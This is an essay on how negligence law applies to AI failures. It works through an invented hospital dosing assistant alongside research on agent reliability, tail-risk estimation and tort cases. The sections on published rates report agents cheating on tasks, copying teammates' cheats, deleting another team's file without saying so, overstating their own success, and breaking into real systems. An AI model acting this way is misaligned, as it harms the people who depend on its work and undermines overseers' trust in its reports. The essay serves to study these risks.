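- **Faults:** they made some calls to outside tools fail, for example by timing out.
- **Environment:** they changed the format of data and tools, such as the names of fields or the way times and dates appeared.
- **Wording:** they had another model rewrite each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations but the same meaning.

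Most models scored near the maximum for robustness to faults and changes in the environment. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, mainly on GAIA, where several models' accuracy fell sharply. Most of the leading models handled rewording well on τ-bench. The researchers suggest that this is because τ-bench's airline system allows only a few valid actions, whereas on the open web, which GAIA tasks use, a slight misreading can lead an agent to a completely different search.

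The high scores need some qualification because the fault test was mild. According to the pseudocode in the paper, the software interrupted 20% of calls but retried each one up to three times, with successive chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would have returned an error to the agent.

The environment test is more relevant to failure B, because changing a time from 14:00 to 2:00 PM is much like changing a strength from 20 milligrams per millilitre to 2%. Current agents mostly handled such changes, but both time formats must have appeared very often in the models' training data, so the format was new only to the benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues stress that they tested only a few of the changes that agents encounter in practice. They left out reorganised databases, new versions of software interfaces and documents with a new layout.

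#### Predictability and overall results

*Predictability* was how well an agent could judge its own success. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They checked its *calibration* (whether tasks rated 80 succeeded about 80% of the time) and its *discrimination* (whether successes got higher ratings than failures). Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but stagnated or got worse on GAIA.

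The researchers also used a language model to look for harmful errors, which they scored separately. The newest models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench. Overall reliability, which combined consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly over the two years, much more slowly than accuracy.

The paper also explains why nobody can yet calculate a single failure rate for an agent. The calculation requires an input distribution, but an agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance. This means q(x) in the formula is unknown, as well as r(x).

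### Borderline cases

#### A deterministic system that changes its answer when the wording changes

Suppose the assistant always gives the same output for the same text. It correctly returns 2 millilitres for "40 mg, vial 20 mg/mL" but wrongly returns 20 millilitres for "40mg pls, vial says 20 per ml". Sampling randomness doesn't cause the error, since r(x), the probability of a wrong answer, is 0 for the first wording and 1 for the second. If the developer tested only tidy wording, the error is a case of distributional unpredictability.

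To the hospital, though, it may look like failure A, because overdoses occur now and then with no obvious pattern. If the hospital randomly sampled nurses' entries and found that 3 in 1,000 led to an overdose, it could use that rate to predict next year's overdoses, provided that nurses kept typing in the same way. A system can therefore have a stable failure rate without any randomness in its output, because the chance lies in which wording a nurse happens to use.

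If testers run each wording of a prompt only once, a changed answer could come from the wording or from random sampling. They can tell which by running each wording several times.

#### A rare input within the tested range

Suppose 1 prescription in 10,000 is for a very premature baby, and the assistant always gets these wrong. The developer tests it on 1,000 prescriptions drawn at random from real use. There is no distribution shift, but the test has a 90% chance of including no prescriptions for such babies.

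Even so, if all 1,000 answers are right, the developer can be 95% confident that the overall failure rate, including failures on inputs that didn't come up, is below about 0.3%. But this limit applies only to the average over all patients. The chance of harm to a premature baby could still be 100%, in which case a hospital that fills 200,000 prescriptions a year would overdose about 20 premature babies a year.

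This is closer to failure B than to failure A, because the same baby's prescription would produce the same overdose every time. But it is much easier to find, because anyone who lists the hospital's patient groups can test each one separately and weight the results by how common the group is. Such checks are worthwhile because models tend to be less consistent on rare material. Fehlauer and colleagues found that language models trained from different seeds agreed less reliably on infrequent words and word pieces than on frequent ones.

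#### An agent whose random early step leads somewhere untested

An agent's first action can determine everything it sees afterwards. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models at a temperature of 0.7, ten times on each of 200 questions that required searching documents. The ten runs took an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different paths, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 70B, the runs first diverged at the second step on about half the questions. Mehta concludes that an early wrong action commits an agent to a wrong path.

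Suppose the dosing assistant looks up each drug before it answers. In 1 run in 200 it happens to open an archived data sheet that uses an obsolete unit, and it then always gets the dose wrong. For the nurse's prescription as a whole, the chance of harm is

r(x) = Σ P(s|x)·h(s)

where s is a situation the agent can reach, P(s|x) is the chance of reaching it from input x, and h(s) is the chance of harm once there. Here r(x) is 0.005 × 1, or 0.5%, if every other situation is safe. Sampling randomness determines P(s|x), while h(s) is high because nobody trained or tested the assistant on the archived sheet.

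Both kinds of unpredictability are therefore necessary for the harm. Developers can look for the error by running the same prescription many times from the start, although there is a 61% chance that none of 100 runs would open the archived sheet. They can also give the assistant the archived sheet directly, which would reveal the error in one run if they thought of it. They would call the failure random if "the input" means only what the nurse typed, and systematic if it means everything the assistant has read so far.

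### How well systems detect unfamiliar conditions

Untested conditions would be less dangerous if a system could recognise them, which engineers call *out-of-distribution detection*, and request help. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes several detection methods but warns that even very large models can be confidently wrong on inputs that are rare or differ from the training data.

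The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested overestimated its chances of success, although most were better than random at telling which tasks they would complete. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through long tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), one of Google's Gemini models estimated after finishing its tasks that it had succeeded on 77% of them, but it had succeeded on only 22%. Asking models to look for bugs in their work made their estimates more accurate, but still too high.

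In *Blind Spots* (2026), AI models predicted their success on an easier and a harder set of computer tasks before starting them. All the models lowered their predictions on the harder set, but their actual success fell further. GLM-5.2, the least overconfident, overestimated its success by 13 percentage points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, overestimated its success by 38 and 41 points.

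Another method is to run the same task several times and check whether the answers agree. Mehta compared this method with stated confidence in three models by measuring how often each method ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. The rate was 48 to 55% for stated confidence and 65 to 74% for agreement between runs, compared with 50% for guessing.

However, repetition can't reveal an error that is the same every time. Each of the four models gave consistently wrong answers to between 5.5 and 10% of Mehta's questions. These made up 61% of the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate and consistent model, but only 25% of Llama's. The true figures are probably somewhat lower, because about 30% of the consistently wrong answers on hard questions were actually right answers with a slightly different spelling or form. If the pattern holds for newer models, repetition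 will catch a smaller share of their errors as they become more consistent.

Specialised systems can check their inputs before they answer. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (2021) describes one that declines to make a prediction when a patient's data look too unfamiliar. The system accepted 75 to 86% of the time periods it received, leaving staff without a prediction for the rest. It rarely rejected every period in which a patient had sepsis.

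More simply, the hospital could use ordinary software to compare the units on each label with a list of those the developer had tested, and send any label with unlisted units to a pharmacist. This would catch failure B on the first vial but miss the ward's decision to dilute the drug, because the nurse would enter the same text as before.

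## Negligence when the failure rate is known

Sampling randomness makes each output uncertain, but over many runs the failures occur at a rate that someone can measure. This suggests that random failures are easier to foresee than other kinds. The argument has three steps:

1. A developer can measure how often a system fails at random.
2. A developer who has measured the rate, or reasonably should have, can foresee the harm.
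3. Liability then depends on whether the developer took reasonable precautions.

The same argument applies to a hospital that uses the system. The argument works well for failure A, in which the assistant returns 20 millilitres instead of 2 in about 1 of 100,000 runs. But measured rates are less precise than the argument implies, and rates measured in testing don't always hold on the ward. The law also lets people ignore some risks they can foresee.

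### What a clean test proves

Suppose a developer runs the assistant n times on prescriptions drawn at random from real use and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing no failures. When p is small, this is about −ln(0.05)/n, or roughly 3/n. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*.

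After 10,000 clean runs, the limit is 3 in 10,000, which still allows up to 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. At the hospital, which fills 200,000 prescriptions a year, that rate would mean 60 overdoses a year. Failure A causes only two, and a test of 10,000 runs would have a 90% chance of missing it. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 clean runs.

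The true rate could be far below the limit, or even zero, so the limit isn't an estimate of it. A test that finds failures does give an estimate, but a rough one if it finds only a few. Three failures in 300,000 runs suggest a rate of 1 in 100,000, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 2.9 in 100,000.

Both calculations assume that the developer recognises every failure and that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. They do not apply to new kinds of input, such as the percentage labels in failure B.

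### Estimating failures too rare to see

When the failure is a single known token, a developer can learn its probability without waiting for it to happen. The software calculates that "20" has a probability of 0.00001, and anyone with access to that number can read it after one run. This is harder when failures take many forms. If the assistant writes out its reasoning before giving a volume, thousands of different texts might end in "20", and the developer would have to add up all their probabilities.

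Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use *importance sampling*, a standard statistical technique, to estimate how often a model produces rare bad outputs. They adjust the model's internal calculations to make a second version that produces bad outputs often. They run that version, then weight each bad output by how much less likely the original model was to produce it.

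Suppose a dosing assistant wrongly returns "20" in 1 of 100,000 runs, and an altered version does so in 1 of 10. Each wrong answer from the altered version then counts as 0.00001/0.1, or 0.0001, of a failure. If 1,000 runs of the altered version produce 100 wrong answers, the estimated failure rate of the original is 100 × 0.0001/1,000, or 0.00001. A thousand runs of the original would have a 99% chance of producing no wrong answers.

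Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary repeated sampling on tests of harmful and misleading answers, using 10 to 20 times fewer runs. Their method requires access to the model's weights, so the model's developer can use it but a hospital that rents the model over the internet can't. They tested it only on fairly small models that don't write out long reasoning.

Their experiments also show how little a single run can reveal. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model trained to refuse them. With greedy decoding, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request at a temperature of 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. A developer who tests with greedy decoding and then sells the system with sampling on could miss most of the requests that can produce harmful answers.

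Wording also made a large difference. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the model Phi-4 had roughly a 1-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer. Another model reworded the request 25 times without trying to trick Phi-4, and one of the new versions raised the chance to 19%. The failure rate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for users who phrase the same request differently.

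#### Forecasting from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how bad the worst inputs will be in a deployment much larger than the test. For each test input, they estimated an *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's output will show some unwanted behaviour. This is r(x) from the risk formula, for one kind of failure. An input can have an elicitation probability of 1 in a million even if the output in the test was harmless, so the test provides information about risk even when no failures occur.

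The researchers then look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of inputs. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prescriptions, 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and 1 in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and the method assumes that it will keep shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold step. For 1 prescription in 10,000, the exponent would be 4.5, a probability of about 1 in 32,000. For 1 in 100,000, it would be 3.375, or about 1 in 2,400.

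Jones and colleagues convert the probabilities to a scale on which this pattern is a straight line, then fit the line to the ten riskiest inputs. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives some reason to expect the pattern.

Most of their forecasts used 100 to 1,000 test inputs to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 inputs. In the main experiments, the inputs were designed to get Anthropic's models to explain how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and about a third were too low. When the researchers used 900 inputs to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

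For a negligence claim, the chance of at least one harmful output in the whole deployment is more useful. Jones and colleagues forecast this chance for up to 500,000 inputs. With 1,000 test inputs, their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20. They expect the method to extend to billions of inputs, but checking forecasts on that scale would have cost too much.

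The method assumes that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't study what happens when the distribution shifts. They suggest that developers build tests from past usage, but note that attackers adapt and customers put models to new uses.

Even if the distributions match, a small test can miss a rare kind of input. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a chat model that should refuse certain requests but is likely to grant them for 1 prompt in 100 million. A million test prompts would probably include no such prompts, but ten billion prompts in use would include about 100.

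They tested the forecast on toxic prompts from real users, defining the risk as the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its risks easier to forecast. During training, their software repeatedly splits a set of inputs into a small test and a large mock deployment, uses the test to forecast the worst risks in the mock deployment, and adjusts the model to reduce the forecast error. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. A version meant to change the model as little as possible improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 new sets of toxic prompts.

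The largest model the researchers trained had 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards. They also warn that a model could learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. They found no such leaks when they checked longer replies from the trained models.

A developer can therefore often measure a random failure rate, but may know it only to within a factor of ten or twenty. Whether that estimate is precise enough for a court depends on what the precautions cost.

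### What published rates tell a deployer

A hospital that buys an AI system usually relies on other people's tests. In early December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests, including one that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up storage space, deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

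| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

A company that now deploys one of these models as an agent could hardly argue that cheating was unforeseeable, since even the best of them cheated in about 1 run in 125. The figures can't show what a company should have foreseen before their publication, although earlier research might.

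These test results are much weaker evidence of how often an agent will cheat in a particular workplace. Gray Swan wrote the scenarios as tests, and they aren't a random sample of any hospital's tasks. The estimates are also imprecise. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheating doesn't always hurt anyone, so to estimate the risk of injury, a hospital would need to multiply the cheating rate by the chance that a cheat leads to injury.

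An average can also hide the difference between random and systematic failure. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% could mean that it cheats in 8% of runs in every scenario, or every time in 2 scenarios out of 25 and never in the others. A hospital might catch the first kind by repeating a task and comparing the results, but not the second. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times and publishes results for each test environment, according to Faisal, so a careful buyer can look for such patterns.

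True rates may be higher than published ones because testers can miss cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to look for cheating in records of its own tests. Because this search can miss cases, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

Failure rates can also rise when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat pass the checks, 94% went on to cheat, including agents of a kind that rarely cheated alone. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A hospital that plans to run a team of agents shouldn't rely on a rate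 measured on agents working alone.

Published rates may also affect how much care a court expects. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that a deployer's duty of care should rise as the deployer becomes better able to make an informed choice. This doesn't oblige every deployer to buy the model with the lowest cheating rate. Herbosch notes that a system can perform worse than its competitors without its developer being negligent, since it may be cheaper or more widely available. Rankings also depend on the hazard. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. But a hospital that saw a cheating rate of 62.8% and still gave the agent access to patient records would need a good reason for that decision.

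### When a defendant may ignore a foreseeable risk

In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the leading English case on small risks, a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and injured Bessie Stone, who was standing in the road outside her house. Witnesses said balls had cleared the fence about six times in the previous thirty years, so the cricket club could foresee that another would and that it might hit someone. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, still held that the club had not been negligent, because the chance of injury was so small that a reasonable person could disregard it.

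A known failure rate therefore makes harm foreseeable without showing that the defendant did anything wrong. In *Bolton v Stone*, the judges considered how often balls had reached the road over the years, not how likely any one stroke was to send a ball there. The hospital might cite the case because each prescription carries a risk of only 1 in 100,000. On the judges' approach, though, its risk is two overdoses a year, ten times the rate of six stray balls in thirty years.

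A small clinic that fills 500 prescriptions a year has a better argument, because at the same failure rate it should expect one overdose every 200 years. The developer's argument is worse, since it should expect 1,000 overdoses if its customers use the assistant 100 million times.

#### Failing to measure

A developer can't avoid liability by choosing not to measure, because reasonable care can include finding out how likely an injury is.

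The fact that nobody else in the industry measures failure rates is also no defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that weather broadcasts had forecast. The tugs had no working radios, and most tug owners didn't supply them. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, writing that an entire trade could be too slow to adopt new equipment. If Angell and colleagues' method becomes standard, a court could make the same criticism of a developer who sampled only one answer per question.

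A smaller company may not have the same means. The hospital can't inspect the weights of a rented model, but it can run old prescriptions through the assistant and count the errors.

### Weighing precautions against the risk

*The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966) limits how far *Bolton v Stone* can excuse someone whose product rarely fails. The ship *Wagon Mound* leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil later caught fire and damaged two other ships. The trial judge found that a reasonable engineer would have known that the oil could burn on water, but would have expected this only in exceptional circumstances.

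The Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from Australia, held the company operating the ship liable. Lord Reid, who had also sat in *Bolton v Stone*, explained that a reasonable person ignores a small but real risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. The company had no such reason, since stopping the leak would have been easy and letting oil escape was wasteful and illegal.

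The clinic's position now looks weaker. One overdose in 200 years may be a small risk, but *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* suggests that the clinic should prevent it if it could do so for a few dollars.

American courts reach a similar result through the Hand formula, which requires a precaution if its burden is less than the expected loss, P × L. Hand set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank in New York Harbor while the man responsible for it was ashore. Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone on board during working hours.

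For failure A, suppose that an average overdose causes $500,000 of harm. P × L is then 0.00001 × $500,000, or $5 per prescription. Over 200,000 prescriptions, this comes to $1 million a year. The hospital could consider three precautions, again with invented costs:

| Precaution | Cost per year | Harm prevented per year | Required by the formula? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run each prescription twice and compare | $2,000 | about $1 million | Yes |
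| Check each volume with an ordinary division formula | $20,000 | about $1 million | Yes |
| Have a pharmacist recalculate every dose | $1.2 million | about $1 million | No |

The second run costs one cent per prescription. The two runs would disagree about four times a year, twice because the first was wrong and twice because the second was. An overdose would require the same mistake in both runs, which has a probability of 1 in 10 billion per prescription. The runs must use different seeds, since the same seed could repeat the error. Changing the sampling settings might cost even less.

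Precautions overlap, so a court shouldn't assess each one as if the others didn't exist. If the hospital already runs every prescription twice, the remaining expected harm from failure A is about $10 a year. Spending another $20,000 on a division formula would then make no sense for this failure alone. (The formula and the pharmacist could also catch mistakes that the assistant makes every time, which the table leaves out.)

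#### When the rate is uncertain

The rough estimates from tail-risk research may be good enough for this purpose. If the hospital's estimate of the failure rate could be wrong by a factor of 20 in either direction, the expected harm is between $50,000 and $20 million a year. Running each prescription twice is worthwhile anywhere in that range. Only the decision about the pharmacist requires a more exact estimate.

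The formula also applies to more testing, which is a precaution. After 10,000 clean runs, the rule of three still allows for up to 60 overdoses a year at the hospital, or $30 million of harm. Another 290,000 runs at one cent each would cost $2,900, so a developer who stopped at 10,000 would have trouble justifying that decision.

However, running the tests often costs less than grading them, because someone has to decide whether each answer is right. If a clinician had to read 290,000 pieces of medical advice at $5 each, the bill would be $1.45 million. Software can easily grade 300,000 dosing answers because a simple formula gives the right volume. But the same software can also check every answer given to real users, so a developer who has it should probably build it into the product.

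Herbosch points out that developers can't improve a system without limit, and that at some point further training costs more than it is worth. In practice, as Judge Richard Posner observed in *McCarty v. Pheasant Run* (1987), juries usually have to judge the factors in the Hand formula by intuition because the parties don't supply the numbers. A developer's test records could supply at least one of those numbers.

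English law doesn't follow the Hand formula exactly. In *Bolton v Stone*, Lord Reid said that if cricket couldn't be played on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it shouldn't be played there, however hard the risk was to reduce. Under the formula, a precaution that is expensive enough is never required, even if the risk is large. But in practice, English courts also weigh costs. In *Latimer v AEC* (1953), a flood left a factory floor slippery, and the House of Lords held that the owner didn't have to close the factory to protect the workers.

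#### Who should take the precaution

According to Herbosch, software developers' two main duties are to make reliable software and to give users adequate instructions for relying on it. Because every AI agent can make mistakes, the second duty includes warning users not to trust an agent's output uncritically.

A useful warning about failure A would give the measured rate, describe the inputs used to measure it, and recommend running each prescription twice. The hospital couldn't tell from a bare statement that "AI can make mistakes" whether to expect two overdoses a year or 2,000. If the hospital received the full warning and ignored it to save $2,000, most of the blame would shift to the hospital. If the developer knew the rate and didn't disclose it, the hospital could say that it had no reason to think a second run was necessary.

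Herbosch also recommends that developers keep accurate logs of a system's performance. To prove factual causation, the patient needs records of which failure occurred, because a second run would have helped only with failure A.

### Why near-certain harm is not usually intentional

The hospital has an 86% chance of at least one overdose in a year. Over five years, it should expect ten, and the chance of at least one is 99.995%. Under section 1 of the Third Restatement, a person intends a result, even one they don't want, if they know that it is substantially certain to follow from what they do. A hospital that keeps using the assistant seems to know this about overdoses, which raises the puzzle of why it wouldn't count as intending them.

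The Restatement's commentary rejects this conclusion. Its examples include a railway company, a knife maker and a landowner who has a tall building put up. Each can be confident that people will get hurt, but none intends the injuries. The commentary would limit the substantial-certainty test to cases where the defendant knows that harm will come to a particular victim, or to someone in a small group of potential victims in one area.

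People ordinarily regard knowingly harming an individual as far worse than running a large project that will predictably injure someone. The law professor Kenneth Simons gave this distinction a qualified defence in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). He argues that merely adding up enough small risks doesn't make running such a project equivalent to knowingly harming an individual.

In Failure A, a nurse who uses the assistant once exposes a patient to a 1-in-100,000 risk. Nobody would call that knowingly harming the patient, and the next use is no worse. If the combined risk counted as intentional harm once harm became nearly certain, a hospital could commit a much more serious wrong just by staying open for another four years, while ten small hospitals that together filled the same number of prescriptions might each avoid doing so.

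Not knowing who the victim will be can't be the whole explanation. Someone who poisons one bottle in a supermarket doesn't know who will buy it, but we would still say they knowingly harmed the buyer. The poisoner's single act is almost certain to injure somebody and has no legitimate purpose, whereas the hospital takes many small risks, each as part of treating the patient who bears it.

This reasoning protects the hospital less if it learns of a systematic error. Suppose staff discover that the assistant gets every percentage label wrong, but they keep using it on those labels without checks. They would then know that a particular patient was almost certain to receive an overdose. Tolerating a known systematic error is therefore closer to intentional harm than tolerating a known random one.

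Statistical knowledge can also increase what a defendant pays, even without intent. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and are added to the victim's compensation, over a fire in a Ford Pinto. There was evidence that Ford's managers knew from crash tests that the fuel tank was vulnerable and decided against inexpensive changes. The court held that conscious disregard of the safety of others was enough to justify punitive damages. A developer who measured failure A and declined to spend one cent per prescription on it could face a similar claim.

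### Whether every large-scale product would be negligent

If knowing the failure rate makes harm foreseeable, and any product with enough users will hurt someone, then the maker of every successful product may seem negligent. A developer whose assistant has failure A would foresee 1,000 overdoses in 100 million uses. Cars and medicines also injure people at rates their makers can predict.

The Hand formula avoids this result because it compares the harm with the cost of preventing it, and many of these costs also grow with the number of uses. If a pharmacist's check costs $6 per prescription and prevents $5 of harm on average, it costs more than the harm it prevents whether there is one prescription or 100 million, so scale alone can't make it negligent to omit the check.

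Scale does matter for precautions with a fixed cost. A check that costs $20,000 a year is worth it for the hospital but not for the clinic, where failure A causes $2,500 of expected harm a year. For the developer, 100 million uses with $5 of expected harm each add up to $500 million. A $1 million change that reduces the failure rate by just 1% would prevent $5 million of that harm. The objection is partly right. A developer with a very large market may have to keep paying for improvements that a small developer could reasonably skip, and an injured patient's lawyers will often be able to find an improvement it missed. But the large developer also spreads the cost over more sales, so the extra care needn't cost more per use.

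A product's benefits count too. In England and Wales, the Compensation Act 2006 lets courts consider whether requiring a precaution would prevent or discourage a desirable activity. Suppose nurses who calculate doses by hand make a tenfold error once in 10,000 prescriptions. The hospital would have 20 overdoses a year without the assistant and two with it, so the decision to use it can hardly be careless.

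That doesn't excuse the hospital from preventing the last two when it could do so for $2,000. Herbosch makes a similar point about a doctor who relies on an AI system that generally outperforms human doctors. The doctor may still be negligent if the system is outdated and worse than others that are reasonably available.

At some point the next improvement will cost more than the harm it prevents. A developer that reaches that point with a failure rate of 1 in 10 million should still expect ten overdoses in 100 million uses. Although it will have foreseen all ten, those patients will not be able to recover damages for negligence. They would need a form of strict liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness.

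## Negligence when the conditions are new

A hospital that has measured failure A knows roughly how many overdoses to expect. For failure B, in which the assistant misreads every percentage label, nobody has measured anything, and a defendant may try to turn that into a defence:

1. The system met conditions unlike those in its training and testing.
2. Nobody could have predicted how it would behave in them.
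3. If nobody could have predicted the behaviour, the resulting harm was unforeseeable.
4. Nobody is liable in negligence for unforeseeable harm.

The last step is more or less right, because a reasonable person doesn't guard against a danger that nobody could have anticipated. And often nobody could have predicted the system's exact behaviour. But conditions that are new to a model may be familiar to people, and people can foresee a harm without being able to predict the behaviour that causes it.

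### New to the model or new to people

An input is new to a model if its training and testing included little or nothing like it. A danger is new to a reasonable person if someone in the defendant's position would not have anticipated it, even after taking ordinary trouble to find out. All four combinations are possible:

| | Danger familiar to people | Danger new to people |
|---|---|---|
| Input familiar to the model | Failure A: a rare wrong dose on an ordinary prescription | A correct dose from a vial with contamination that nobody knew was possible |
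| Input new to the model | The Tempe crash: a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | A sepsis model's first COVID-19 patients |

The defence needs a danger that was new to people. Evidence about what the model had seen in training doesn't establish that.

#### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it predicted her path poorly. The NTSB found that the design "did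 not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

The situation was new to the software, but people cross roads away from crosswalks every day. A jury wouldn't need to know anything about machine learning to decide whether the developer of a self-driving car should expect people to do this. No jury had to decide, because Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks.

Rane uses the crash to show how hard it is to know what an AI system has learned, arguing that the precise cause is unclear and could even be a lack of red-headed jaywalkers in the training data. The NTSB's findings point to a more ordinary explanation. Engineers had decided how the software would predict the path of each type of object, and they hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross in the wrong place.

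Failure B belongs in the same cell of the table as Tempe. Percentage strengths are common on drug labels, and any pharmacist can convert them. Anthropic reported in 2026 that some of its models had broken into real computer systems after they had been wrongly told that their surroundings were simulated. Engineers can anticipate mistakes in setting up a test even if they can't predict what a model will do as a result.

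#### Dangers that nobody knew about

*Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) concerned two men who were paralysed from the waist down after minor operations at an English hospital on the same day in 1947. The anaesthetist had injected them with a spinal anaesthetic from glass ampoules, which the hospital kept in phenol, a disinfectant. The court found that phenol had seeped into the ampoules through cracks too fine to see.

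The Court of Appeal held that nobody had been negligent, because doctors in 1947 didn't know that this could happen. A textbook first warned of it in 1951. Lord Justice Denning said that the court "must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles". The hospital could have cheaply dyed the phenol so that any contamination showed, but the law requires even a cheap precaution only if someone has a reason to take it.

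If the hospital had used the dosing assistant, the prescription and label would have contained nothing new for the model and its answer would have been correct, so no amount of testing the model would have revealed the danger.

Doctors first identified COVID-19 at the end of 2019, so no developer could have trained a sepsis model on it before then. In the first days of treating COVID-19 patients, a hospital could reasonably have said that it hadn't expected the disease to disrupt its sepsis alerts. That argument would have become weaker every week. By April 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan had complained and the hospital had paused the alerts.

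The defence in *Roe* also lasts only until the danger is known. Denning said that hospitals could expect courts to find them negligent if they kept storing ampoules the old way after the warning. Likewise, once a hospital knows that the assistant has misread one percentage label, it can't call the next such overdose unforeseeable. A developer with many customers may learn of these errors sooner than any one hospital if it collects reports.

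### Why not knowing is different from expecting no harm

In terms of the Hand formula, the defence assumes that the probability of harm is zero, or close to it, when nobody can predict the system's behaviour. But a reasonable person who doesn't know whether the assistant can read percentages should think that it might not be able to.

Suppose the hospital's chief pharmacist thinks there is a 95% chance that the assistant reads percentages as well as other labels, and a 5% chance that it always gets them wrong. The expected failure rate on the new labels is then

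0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.05

This is 5,000 times the rate of failure A. The expected rate is so high because the pharmacist can't predict what the assistant will do.

Staff would probably notice the problem long before the new vials caused 4,000 overdoses. If they noticed after ten, at $500,000 each, the harm would be $5 million, and avoiding a 5% chance of it would be worth $250,000. Testing the assistant on a few of the new labels might take $50 of the pharmacist's time, which would be worthwhile even if the chance of a systematic error were only 1 in 100,000. Having a pharmacist recalculate all 4,000 doses from the new vials, at $6 each, would cost $24,000, which would be worthwhile if the chance of a systematic error were above about 1 in 200.

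A hospital doesn't have to test everything that changes. A new supplier's labels may also have a different logo, typeface and colour, but a reasonable person would worry about the units first because the dose depends on them. The difficult cases are changes that look harmless to people but affect the model's behaviour, as when an agent fails because a user phrased an instruction differently. A hospital may have a good defence in such a case, but a developer who knows that models are sensitive to wording may not.

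### Who is able to foresee the failure

Rane bases a theory on this difference. People predict one another's behaviour by imagining what others think and want, and they tend to do the same with a machine that writes like a person, which can mislead them. When Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine, Claude stocked tungsten cubes, which Rane thinks no human in charge would have done. Developers are better placed than users to anticipate such behaviour because they can run a system many times and know from experience to expect surprises.

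The "paradox" in Rane's title is that the companies best able to discover harmful behaviour have little incentive to look for it. Rane therefore wants courts to presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour, and to require developers who disagree to produce evidence. That evidence could include published analyses of how the system behaves, independent tests on a representative sample of real uses, and a new review whenever someone wants to use the system for another purpose.

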